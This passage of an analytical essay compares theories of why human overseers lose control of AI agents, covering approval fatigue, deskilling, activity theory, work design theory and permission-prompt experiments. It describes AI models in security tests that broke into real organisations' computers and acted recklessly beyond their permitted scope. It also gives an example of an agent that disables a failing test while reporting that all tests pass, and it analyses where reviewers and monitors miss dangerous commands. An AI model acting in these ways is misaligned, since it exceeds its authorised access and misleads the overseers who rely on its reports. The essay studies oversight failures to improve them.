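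A further experiment makes it harder to blame the number of prompts alone. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote rules in advance about what the agent could do freely, what it had to ask about and what it must never do. They saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task than people using the other designs, yet they approved more of those actions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out under their rules. If fatigue were the main problem, fewer prompts should have made them better at rejecting these actions. But they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

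### Losing skill through disuse

Bainbridge's paper is best known for its argument about skill. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running.

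Bainbridge argued that knowledge also fades, because people retrieve what they use often, and that they learn how a process works only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

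Gan and Gan summarise findings that unused cognitive skills decay faster than unused physical ones, and that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Some regulators already require practice. An airline pilot in the United States must have made three take-offs and landings in the preceding 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

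The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which the doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

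A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used the software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% afterwards. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find growths but may have been searching less actively, which is closer to a lapse of attention than to a loss of skill. However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a modest effect, particularly among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did very few examinations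 in the last phase.

Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with the software later did better on measures of quality. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest where the machine takes over the practice entirely, and programming with agents is getting close to that. Anthropic estimates in its economic research that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session with its coding agent but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. They keep practising what to ask for but get much less practice in carrying out the plan, which is where the mistake with the ignored refund occurred.

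Gan and Gan add a reason why an organisation might let skill decline deliberately. In their model, *K* is the amount of human skill, *G* is the precision of an automated checker and *m* is the probability of missing an error while the checker works. Under most of the conditions they consider,

∂²*m* / ∂*K*∂*G* > 0.

A more skilled reviewer misses fewer errors, but extra skill makes less difference when the checker is better, so a manager who has to pay for practice will buy less of it. In the model's numerical example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and the one with the worst detects 86.8%. When the checker first fails, the first organisation detects 21.5% and the second 75.0%. These figures come from assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it when they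 decide how much to spend on practice.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi combine these mechanisms in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the agent's user has her own work to finish and must also authorise the agent's steps. To authorise them well, she would have to follow plans, commands and results that arrive faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick judgements. Meanwhile, the agent does the tasks that would have kept her competent to judge the agent's work.

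Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it, though they offer no measurements showing that it has. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent. If developers treat her approval as a sign of success and train the next system on it, they will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next overseer even less careful.

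They ran no experiment of their own. Their evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study, research on AI and critical thinking, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints from bloggers and an anonymous Reddit user about how tedious supervision is. The interviews with 17 developers are more relevant. One developer who wanted to change a font size first spent quite a while working out the agent's code. That shows delegated work is hard to review, but any programmer finds a stranger's code hard to read, whether they have supervised agents for a day or a year. Most of this evidence is about people using AI to do a task. The claim that *overseeing* AI erodes attention and skill goes further, and is most plausible where the same person does both.

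Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But there is some evidence that people do adapt. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupt it more when something looks unusual. This may be a better use of limited attention, provided they interrupt at the right moments.

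### Remedies in the interface and the organisation

Several of their remedies change what the overseer sees. A system could make her record her own judgement before showing her the agent's, ask for approval only where it matters, or present related changes together. Anthropic describes a similar feature in *Trustworthy agents*, which lets the user approve a whole plan instead of each step. But the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* tended to assume that an agent had followed its plan, so a good plan could make them check the result less carefully.

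*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a display that shows what an action would bring about in combination with the agent's earlier actions. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than reviewers who had the same evidence as a log. The sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals. If it holds up, it favours the attention account, because the reviewers needed neither new motives nor a new employer. (An activity theorist would reply that changing the display changes the activity system.)

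For employers, Mitchell and her colleagues recommend regular work without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. They also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but admit that this is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. Planted errors could make reviewers stop trusting the system, which is why Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert. A team could reduce that risk by telling reviewers afterwards which errors it had planted.

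### What the two views actually disagree about

People who hold this view accept that organisations matter. Bainbridge described a job that was very boring and very responsible, and knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching to manual control. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* gives a newer example from cloud computing, where developers bypass company procedures and systems can become less dependable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

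The disagreement is about how pressures such as deadlines affect a reviewer. A deadline can tire her or cut her time, so that she still wants to find the defect but fails. If it has also changed her aim to clearing the queue, rest and training might only help her clear it faster. Someone who explains lost control purely by attention and skill accepts the first effect but doesn't think the second is needed to explain the loss.

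Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't hold the pure view. They want employers to remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and to keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. The second proposal makes little sense unless incentives can change what an overseer wants. Following Sterz and colleagues, they also require that the overseer want to do the job well. An activity theorist would probably start with such measures, which are only one of their six groups of remedies.

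Two of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed show how hard it is to tell the effects apart. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another built prototypes for demonstrations and was happy to let the agent "run wild". Neither attributed their approach to tiredness or lack of skill. Activity theory, which the interviewers did not use, would explain how closely each developer checked the code by the object of the work. A psychologist could answer that both were sensibly saving their attention for the places where mistakes matter most. Deciding between these readings would require a case where a reviewer has the time and skill to find mistakes, and the mistakes matter as much as ever, but the reviewer stops looking for them.

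## The objections that activity theory predicts little and neglects power

An activity theorist can cite the object of each developer's work to explain why the developer who read every line behaved differently from the one who let the agent "run wild". But the same concept could also have explained the opposite behavior. If the first developer had skimmed, the theorist could have pointed to a deadline, and if the second had read everything, to a demonstration on which a contract depended. Perhaps activity theory describes lost control well without explaining it. Other critics think activity theorists treat conflicts between managers and workers as if they were merely parts of a system that fit together badly.

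### What a researcher can do with a theory

Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, put the first complaint, that activity theory predicts little, in a usable form. She worked at IBM on computer support for group work, and she asked what researchers in that field need from a theory. It should have descriptive power, which helps them describe a workplace, and rhetorical power, which helps them name what matters there so they can discuss it and persuade others. It should also have inferential power, which lets them draw conclusions about things nobody has observed yet, such as what will happen when a firm introduces a new program. Finally, it should have application power, which helps them turn a description into a design.

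Halverson rated activity theory highly for how it names things. If an analyst calls a ruler a mediating artefact, readers know that the ruler does something in the work that deserves a closer look. She also gave the theory some credit for inference, because activity theorists specify how the named parts relate and so can reason with the concepts as well as with their data. But she wrote that good naming "both binds and blinds" the people who use activity theory, and she compared theories to dark glasses, which sharpen the contrast of some things while others fade.

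Halverson's main reservation was that activity theorists tend to treat a tool as a whole object, which gives a designer little to work with. She took an example from a study of customer support at Hewlett-Packard by Collins, Shukla and Redmiles. An employee told them that a chat program's little window could disappear from view, while another program displayed a big yellow screen that nobody could miss. Halverson thought that an analyst who looked directly at what each program put on the screen might have found this useful detail even if the employee had never mentioned it.

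### Following a number through a phone call

Halverson preferred distributed cognition, a theory that Edwin Hutchins had been developing since the mid-1980s, partly by studying navigation teams on ships. Researchers who use it treat people and their equipment as one system that processes information. They track where a piece of information is, what form it takes and what moves it on.

With Mark Ackerman, she studied a hotline that answered personnel questions at a large company. In one call, somebody such as a mortgage lender wants to know whether a person works there. The call-taker, whom they call Joan, opens a record in the call-tracking system and types the name as she spells it aloud, then does the same with the social security number. The staff database runs only on a terminal that the group shares, about three metres away. So Joan copies the number onto paper, unplugs her headset and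 walks over to look it up.

The analyst follows the number from the caller's voice through the telephone to Joan's working memory, then to the record on her screen, the piece of paper and the database. From this list, Halverson could see at once that a designer might connect the two computer systems, which would remove the paper and the walk, along with most of Joan's part in the task. An activity theorist would class the paper and both systems as "tools", and might find a contradiction between those tools and the aim of answering callers quickly. That would be correct, but much less specific than noticing the number on the paper.

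Someone could use the same method on an agent that has switched off a failing test. The agent's log of edits records the change, but its summary leaves this out and reports that all tests pass. The review display then collapses the test file, so the reviewer never learns that the test is off. The team can test a specific fix by changing the display and counting how many reviewers now notice. The method is less useful for explaining why the team chose that display or why the reviewer had only four minutes, which are the questions an activity theorist would ask.

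Halverson also argued that activity theorists have difficulty with automated parts of a task, because they build the activity system around an individual subject. Nardi (2002), in *Coda and Response to Christine Halverson*, called this a misreading. She replied that activity theorists think a person cannot be separated from other people, tools and history, so they do not start with an individual and then add a social world. Her objection to Hutchins's definition of cognition seems stronger than this defence. Hutchins defined cognition as a kind of computation so that the definition could cover both people and devices, and Nardi objected that this leaves out interpretation and judgement.

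In *Looks Fine to Me*, some participants produced output that revealed a silent defect but didn't realise what it meant. An analyst tracking the information would have recorded that it arrived. Halverson acknowledged that her analyses usually left out what goes on inside people's heads, because nobody can observe it, though she thought one could sometimes infer it. This is a serious gap when studying overseers, because they need to understand what they see as well as see it.

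### How much the fieldwork contributes

Both theories require researchers to watch people work for a long time, so Halverson asked how much of their success came from the watching and how much from the theory. She believed that the theories added something, but set the question aside because it applied to both equally. The question is also awkward for the evidence on automated work. In the best episode in Norros's study of the gear plant, operators reset a machine again and again before they looked for the cause. This would be just as striking if an observer who knew nothing of activity theory had recorded it.

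Nardi found the suggestion "provocative and somewhat disturbing" and partly agreed, suspecting that careful observation is sometimes enough. But she wrote that anthropologists had been observing carefully for 150 years and had made little theoretical progress, because they stayed so close to each particular case. Researchers need a fixed unit of analysis, as biologists need the concept of a species, so that they can compare cases instead of starting from scratch in each new workplace.

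This is a good defence of having general concepts, but it doesn't show that these particular concepts help anyone foresee anything. Nardi presented them as working hypotheses, to be judged by their usefulness. She even printed a poem that the designer Thomas Erickson wrote in response to a draft of Halverson's essay. In the poem, prediction is theory's "holy grail" and most who seek it fail.

### A diagram that fits every activity

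The philosopher David Bakhurst raised a related objection to Engeström's triangle in 2009. The triangle suits places like clinics, where it is fairly clear who the subject is, what they are working on and which tools they use. It is much less informative as a general schema for human activity, because an analyst can fill in its six parts for almost anything people do. Handbook writers on human-computer interaction have similarly called activity theory a descriptive framework, not a predictive theory.

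Some supporters of activity theory concede that it predicts little. In *Making HCI Theory Work*, Clemmensen, Kaptelinin and Nardi (2016) analysed 109 papers on human-computer interaction that made substantial use of the theory. Five examined the theory itself, 16 used it to build a new analytical tool, 30 to work out a concept, 41 to interpret data and 17 to guide design. They noted that the empirical studies contained no specific predictions about the nature of work or how computers could support it. They also reported that practical guidance for designers was missing, as Halverson had complained 14 years earlier. Kaptelinin and Nardi have both written books promoting activity theory, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

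They reply that researchers use a theory for several purposes and remake it as they go, so prediction is only one standard to judge it by. That seems fair for a designer who wants a fresh way of looking at a hospital ward. But a rich description is not enough to show that conflicts in the work system *cause* overseers to lose control. Clemmensen and colleagues praise the theory for being extremely flexible, which is close to what Bakhurst objected to.

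Most of the papers they counted did not use the concept of contradiction, which activity theorists rely on to explain change. Only 24 did, whereas 49 used the concept of context. The theory may have a poor record of prediction partly because few people have tried to predict with it.

### Security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The company has published a good deal about how it organised these tests, so they are a fairer way to assess activity theory than an invented example.

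Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computers before it releases them. In a typical exercise, the model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm knew.

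The earliest incident dates from January, but Anthropic only began looking in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic found three incidents within two days. The two victims it had reached by the end of the month hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for outside investigators. It says each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work without a human turn. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the overseers had no epistemic access when it mattered. They presumably could have stopped a run, but they had no reason to.

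No activity theorist appears to have analysed these incidents, so what follows applies the theory to Anthropic's own account. The two firms' activity systems shared an object, which was a realistic test. The firms divided the labour so that each could assume the other had checked the connection. The rules dated from a time when an exercise with fictional contents seemed harmless. Anthropic had started in February 2025 with 40 challenges and a much weaker model. As the models improved, they came into conflict with those rules, which activity theory calls a secondary contradiction.

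One can add a contradiction between linked activities, in this case security work and evaluation. In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For the most part, the company only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. On this reading, the object of the security staff's activity didn't include the evaluations.

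This explanation is reasonable and leads to sensible repairs. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what it must not touch, and to monitor each run as it happens. But if someone at Irregular had happened to close the connection, the object, rules and division of labour would have been the same, and an analyst could have used the same diagram to explain the safe result.

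| Part of the system | The arrangement | Explanation after a break-in | Explanation after a safe test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A realistic test of what the model can do | Realism mattered more to both firms than containment | Both firms wanted a valid test, so both took care over it |
| Tools | Exercise environment, prompt, transcripts | People trusted a prompt that was wrong | With a sealed environment, nobody needed to watch |
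| Rules | Run the model without its usual safeguards | The rule removed the last barrier | The rule suited a sealed environment |
| Division of labour | Irregular builds the exercise, Anthropic writes the prompt | Each firm left the check to the other | Each firm did what it knew best |

Some real cases also ended safely. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them ended in a break-in. The review doesn't report how many of the others had a live connection, so outsiders can't work out how dangerous the fault itself was. Anthropic also found that models had used various faulty settings in its own test environments, but none of these had led to harm outside. METR (2026), a nonprofit that also tests models, reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. To pass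 a test of prediction, an activity theorist would have had to examine these organisations beforehand and identify the arrangement that would fail.

Anthropic's explanation has also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. In a simulated exercise that couldn't be solved within its permitted scope, one of the models involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The organisation around the test was the same for all three, so it can't account for the difference.

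An activity theorist could accommodate this by looking at how the company trains its models. Anthropic reports that early in 2026 its staff were producing training environments faster than they could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company suspects that the flaws that got through contributed to the incidents. The situation resembles that of a code reviewer with an overflowing queue. But the diagram fits the July and September explanations equally well, and the analyst would be adding another triangle after learning the result, one that could have been left out if the models had behaved well.

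The objection that the theory predicts little seems right in this case. Yoon, Ham and Yoon's analysis of nuclear accidents had the same weakness, because it included no uneventful cases for comparison. The organisation may still have mattered. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That claim identifies one missing check, and it is clear what would make it false. An activity theorist would need to make the claims about objects and divisions of labour equally definite.

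### Listening for contradictions

Analysts can make claims about contradictions more definite by settling in advance what counts as a sign of one. Engeström and Sannino tried this in *Discursive manifestations of contradictions in organizational change efforts*. They first searched their transcripts for particular words and phrases, then sorted what they found into four types, from dilemmas to double binds. Critical conflicts and double binds were the best guides to contradictions in the system. Under this scheme, an analyst can claim a contradiction only if someone has talked in one of these ways. Engeström and Sannino asked for further testing, which might lead to better categories.

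Ros and Grossen (2020) tried the scheme on ordinary meetings in *Learning through obstacles in an interprofessional team meeting*. They recorded 22 weekly meetings of a Swiss team that coordinates care for people with both an intellectual disability and a psychiatric disorder. In one sixteen-minute discussion, a psychologist explains that she has learned through an informal chat, not from the patient himself, that his girlfriend is also in the team's care. She first presents this as a complication, then as a personal doubt about winning his trust while she knows things he hasn't shared. The team soon discusses a dilemma between confidentiality and openness towards the patient. By the end, they see a problem in how their work is organised as well as in how people get on.

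The study shows that a group can move from a personal explanation to a systemic one by talking. It also reveals a weakness in the scheme, which is that researchers define "double bind" differently. On Engeström and Sannino's definition, a reviewer who must keep choosing between approving code unread and holding up the release is in a double bind. Ros and Grossen would call this a dilemma, because the reviewer is choosing between unsatisfactory solutions. They reserve "double bind" for two contradictory messages that the recipient cannot discuss. The difference matters if double binds are especially good evidence of a contradiction.

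A more basic limitation for the oversight of agents is that the scheme depends on people noticing trouble and talking about it. Someone who approves changes alone may say nothing all day. At Anthropic and Irregular, nobody could have voiced a dilemma about the open connection before July, because nobody knew it was open. The scheme could detect deadline pressure or an unworkable rule, which people do complain about, but an analyst would still have to show that teams with more of these complaints also miss more of their agents' mistakes.

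### Managers, workers and blame

The critics who write about power mostly share Engeström's Marxist starting point and think he has not kept to it. Avis (2007), in *Engeström's version of activity theory*, argued that the approach pushes social antagonism to the margins and can easily turn into a "conservative praxis". Avis (2009), in *Transformation or transformism*, added that it neglects the wider society in which activity systems are located. "Transformism" is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for change that makes real concessions but stays within existing social arrangements.

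In *From 'activity' to 'labour'* (2008), Warmington explains in more detail what is left out. He thinks researchers use "contradiction" for two things. One is a lack of fit in local work, such as an approval rule that doesn't suit a fast agent. The other arises because an employer buys people's capacity to work, which Marx called labour-power, and tries to get as much out of it as possible, while the workers have their own reasons to resist. He also accuses Engeström of conflating the division of labour between specialists with the division between managers and staff.

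The difference matters in practice for the invented software team whose agents raised the number of changes from 40 to 80. Suppose a researcher looking for lack of fit helps the team install an automatic check, which clears 40 harmless changes. The reviewers again have 30 minutes for each remaining change, and the tool no longer conflicts with the rule. If the manager then halves the review hours to save money, the reviewers have only 15 minutes per change again. Warmington's view gives a reason to expect this cut, because it starts from the employer's interest in getting more out of each hour. Many managers wouldn't make the cut, though, and Warmington doesn't estimate how many would.

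His own example comes from a project he managed in English children's services. In one local authority, the researchers ran a series of workshops with a new team of education staff, later joined by social care staff. The staff said they were held back by senior managers who were still organised along the old professional lines and didn't communicate with them. They persuaded the researchers to summarise these tensions for a meeting of mid-level managers. But Warmington reports that they were reluctant to confront the senior managers themselves, since that could have led to open conflict. They had identified the contradiction quite well but lacked the power to do anything about it.

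*Where is the primary contradiction?* (2020) argues that Marx's basic contradiction lies in how surplus is extracted from living labour, rather than in the double character of commodities, where Engeström places it. A researcher's choice between the two can determine the course of a whole project. A researcher who follows the article would ask what a reviewer's hour costs and also who keeps the gain when an agent makes that hour more productive.

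In *The Future of Activity Theory*, Engeström (2008) accepted part of the criticism, conceding that it is "not easy" to show hierarchical power within a single activity system. He proposed treating management as a separate system with its own object and showing how rules flow from managers to workers. He added the client as a third system so that the analysis would not be reduced to a struggle between managers and workers. In a software firm, the managers might be focused on a release date, the reviewers on code they can vouch for, and the customers on a program that works.

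This is an improvement, but an arrow labelled "rules" doesn't show who can refuse. Effective control depends on whether a reviewer's objection can stop a release, and an analyst would have to find that out separately. The answer belongs under the theory's division of labour, but researchers often seem to leave it out. Clemmensen and colleagues saw little consideration of economy or history in the papers they analysed. In the same lecture, Engeström complained that critics ignore concrete studies and pointed to the rapid growth in citations of activity theory, but that growth shows only that many people find the theory useful for something.

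In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described one way power can directly affect oversight, which she called the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, even though the operator had little control over it. A reviewer whose name is on hundreds of approvals she had no time to consider could easily be blamed in this way.

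If one looks only for lack of fit, an approval rule that no longer catches defects is a problem the team should want to solve. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests that a firm might keep the rule anyway because it still identifies someone to hold responsible. The objection about power can therefore help explain why a failing rule survives. However, Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests didn't follow it, since no one had been approving the models' steps and Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

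### Work design theory as a more testable account

Organisational psychologists have another way of explaining performance by how work is arranged. Work design theory concerns features of a job that researchers can measure with a questionnaire, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* has already applied it to overseers. In the best-known version, which Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published in the 1970s, workers rate their job from 1 to 7 on five features. These are the variety of skills it requires (*V*), how far they complete a whole piece of work (*I*, for task identity), its significance to others (*S*), their autonomy (*A*) and the feedback they get from the work itself (*F*). The job's power to motivate is then

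(*V* + *I* + *S*) / 3 × *A* × *F*.

Suppose that a programmer who writes and reviews code rates these at 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4, which gives a score of about 107. After her team adopts agents she only approves changes, and she rates them at 3, 3, 6, 3 and 2. The score falls to 24, although the work is as significant as ever. Because the formula multiplies feedback by the rest, it also implies which repair would help most. Raising variety by three points would bring the score up to 30. Raising feedback by three points, perhaps by telling her within a day which defects she had missed, would bring it up to 60. (These ratings are invented, but a researcher could collect real ones before and after a team adopts agents.)

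One of the formula's testable claims failed. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed the evidence in 1987 and found that adding the five ratings predicted people's responses to their jobs at least as well as multiplying them. That undermines the argument for starting with feedback. It is hard to think of a comparable finding that has forced activity theorists to give up part of the triangle.

This tradition also addresses power, at least modestly. Robert Karasek argued in 1979 that high demands do the most harm when workers have little say in how to meet them. By his account, a reviewer who faces twice as many changes should suffer more strain if she can't alter the approval rule than if she can, which a researcher could check by comparing teams. His model doesn't explain why some employers give reviewers a say and others don't, which is what Warmington wanted to explain.

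Work design theory therefore looks like the more testable account of how an overseer's job affects the overseer, but it covers less. It mainly predicts motivation, satisfaction and strain, and someone would still have to show that a more motivated reviewer catches more silent defects. Its unit of analysis is the job, so it explains little when control is lost between two firms. In the tests Anthropic ran with Irregular, there would have been no job to rate, since apparently nobody was assigned to watch the runs as they happened.

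## Whether the rival accounts predict different things about approving an agent's actions

Permission prompts are a good way to test the criticism that activity theory predicts little. People must approve or reject each prompt, so a researcher can insert a dangerous command, change one feature of the situation and count how many people approve the command. If activity theory and the account based on attention and skill always made the same predictions, a team would have little practical reason to care which was right.

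No activity theorist appears to have published predictions about permission prompts. The predictions in the table are derived from Leontiev's and Engeström's definitions, and another reader might derive different ones. The attention column uses the pure version of the attention account, in which outside pressures matter only if they tire people or leave them less time.

| What changes | Attention and skill | Activity theory (derived here) | What the derivation needs |
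|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts in a session | People catch fewer dangers, and a rest helps | They catch fewer as approving becomes an operation, and a rest helps little | Leontiev's levels, which give no rate |
| Danger becomes rarer | They catch fewer | They catch fewer, because nothing obstructs the routine | The levels, plus the assumption that missed dangers stay silent |
| The reviewer owns the work | No change if she knows the code equally well | She catches more | The concept of object, plus the assumption that owning code makes its safety part of her object |
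| A rule rewards speed | She catches fewer only if she has less time | She catches fewer even with the same time | A conflict between rule and object, plus the assumption that the rule wins |
| Colleagues see the review | Little change | She catches more if they value care, fewer if they value speed | Community and rules, plus a prior study of what this team values |

The accounts agree about the direction of the first two effects and disagree about the other three. For those three, activity theory's predictions depend most on assumptions from outside the theory. Engeström's concept of contradiction implies that a speed rule will cause trouble for someone who is trying to be thorough, but it doesn't determine whether speed or thoroughness will suffer. Norros's observation that people drift towards shortcuts supplies a direction, but it comes from observing a gear plant and isn't part of the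 theory's definitions.

Psychologists have more research to draw on for the two effects that both accounts predict. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary filters for the same coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. It argues that the second can be less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that data labellers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items.

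Rest relieves tiredness, but a short break may not undo habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they have seen many times. A psychologist who relies on habituation therefore expects almost the same thing as an activity theorist who expects approving to become an operation. Researchers can separate tiredness from routine by counting prompts, but they can't use those counts to tell which theory of routine is right.

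### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, it published the largest experiment on approving an agent's actions. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous, so the user sees far fewer approval prompts. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking people for approval.

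The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose, not on their own code or on real projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.)

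The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected six that the classifier had allowed, so adding this kind of human review to the classifier would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

However, the commands in the experiment were unusually plain. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported that an earlier classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. At the time, the company described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical infrastructure. The testers' 13.6% is a poor estimate of what such review can achieve, because very few of them seem to have reviewed the commands carefully.

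Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits equally well with approval fatigue and with Leontiev's example of the learner driver, whose deliberate actions become automatic with practice. The session had no rest period or change of task, either of which might have distinguished the two explanations.

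Even the fall is less certain than it looks. Each tester faced one dangerous command, so the figures compare testers who faced it early with others who faced it late, rather than tracking the same people as they tire. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor decided when each tester would face the command. If the timing depended on how the session went, people who clicked through prompts quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the late group would have contained more of them.

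More important, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Tiredness within the session can explain at most the later drop of 12 percentage points in the share they caught. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, or some of them may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", while the chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI tools, calls them "paid developers". Anthropic doesn't report whether they could identify the command as dangerous when asked directly, which would have shown how much of the problem was a lack of skill.

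An activity theorist would probably look first at what the testers were working for. They had no stake in the code and would never have to maintain it, so they could reasonably have treated finishing a paid session as their object. On that reading, programmers working on their own products should do considerably better than 13.6%. On the pure attention account, they should do about the same if they have the same skill and see as many prompts. The experiment can't show which prediction is right because it had no group with a stake in the code.

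### Approval over months

A study that follows the same people for longer can better show whether tiredness is a sufficient explanation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in public projects over seven months. They divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth and 42.4% in the latest. Over the same span, the average number of comments reviewers wrote on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

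The tiredness a tester feels after 50 prompts doesn't last seven months, so this pattern favours some kind of routine. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation. The agents may instead have improved and deserved more approvals, but the reviewers' experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, and better agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. However, Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and 28% of the reviewers became less approving. They also studied reviews of finished changes, which people can read at leisure, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them in the middle of something else.

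Activity theorists would also expect an obstruction to break the routine. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did catch more silent defects immediately after a visible failure, which one can read as an operation turning back into a conscious action, though the paper doesn't use those terms. But overall, they caught about 40% of the silent defects both before and after a visible failure. If a failure does restore attention, the effect seems to wear off within a task or so.

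### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which looks like strong evidence that attention isn't the whole problem.

Users could be approving commands more often than plans only because commands are less often unsuitable. Suppose that 2% of commands and 40% of plans don't suit the user. A perfectly attentive user would then approve 98% of the commands and 60% of the plans, which is very close to what Anthropic found. Unsuitable plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind. We therefore can't conclude from the two approval rates that people are careless with commands, although the experiment suggests that many are.

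People may also examine plans more closely than commands because a plan concerns the goal they set, so rejecting it is a conscious action in Leontiev's sense. A command, such as one to list the files in a folder, concerns a step that the user may never have thought about. An activity theorist would therefore expect people to examine plans more closely even if bad plans were as rare as bad commands. A psychologist could make the same prediction just from how much information the user is shown. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans come with much more information than the typical command prompt, which displays a raw command on a single line.

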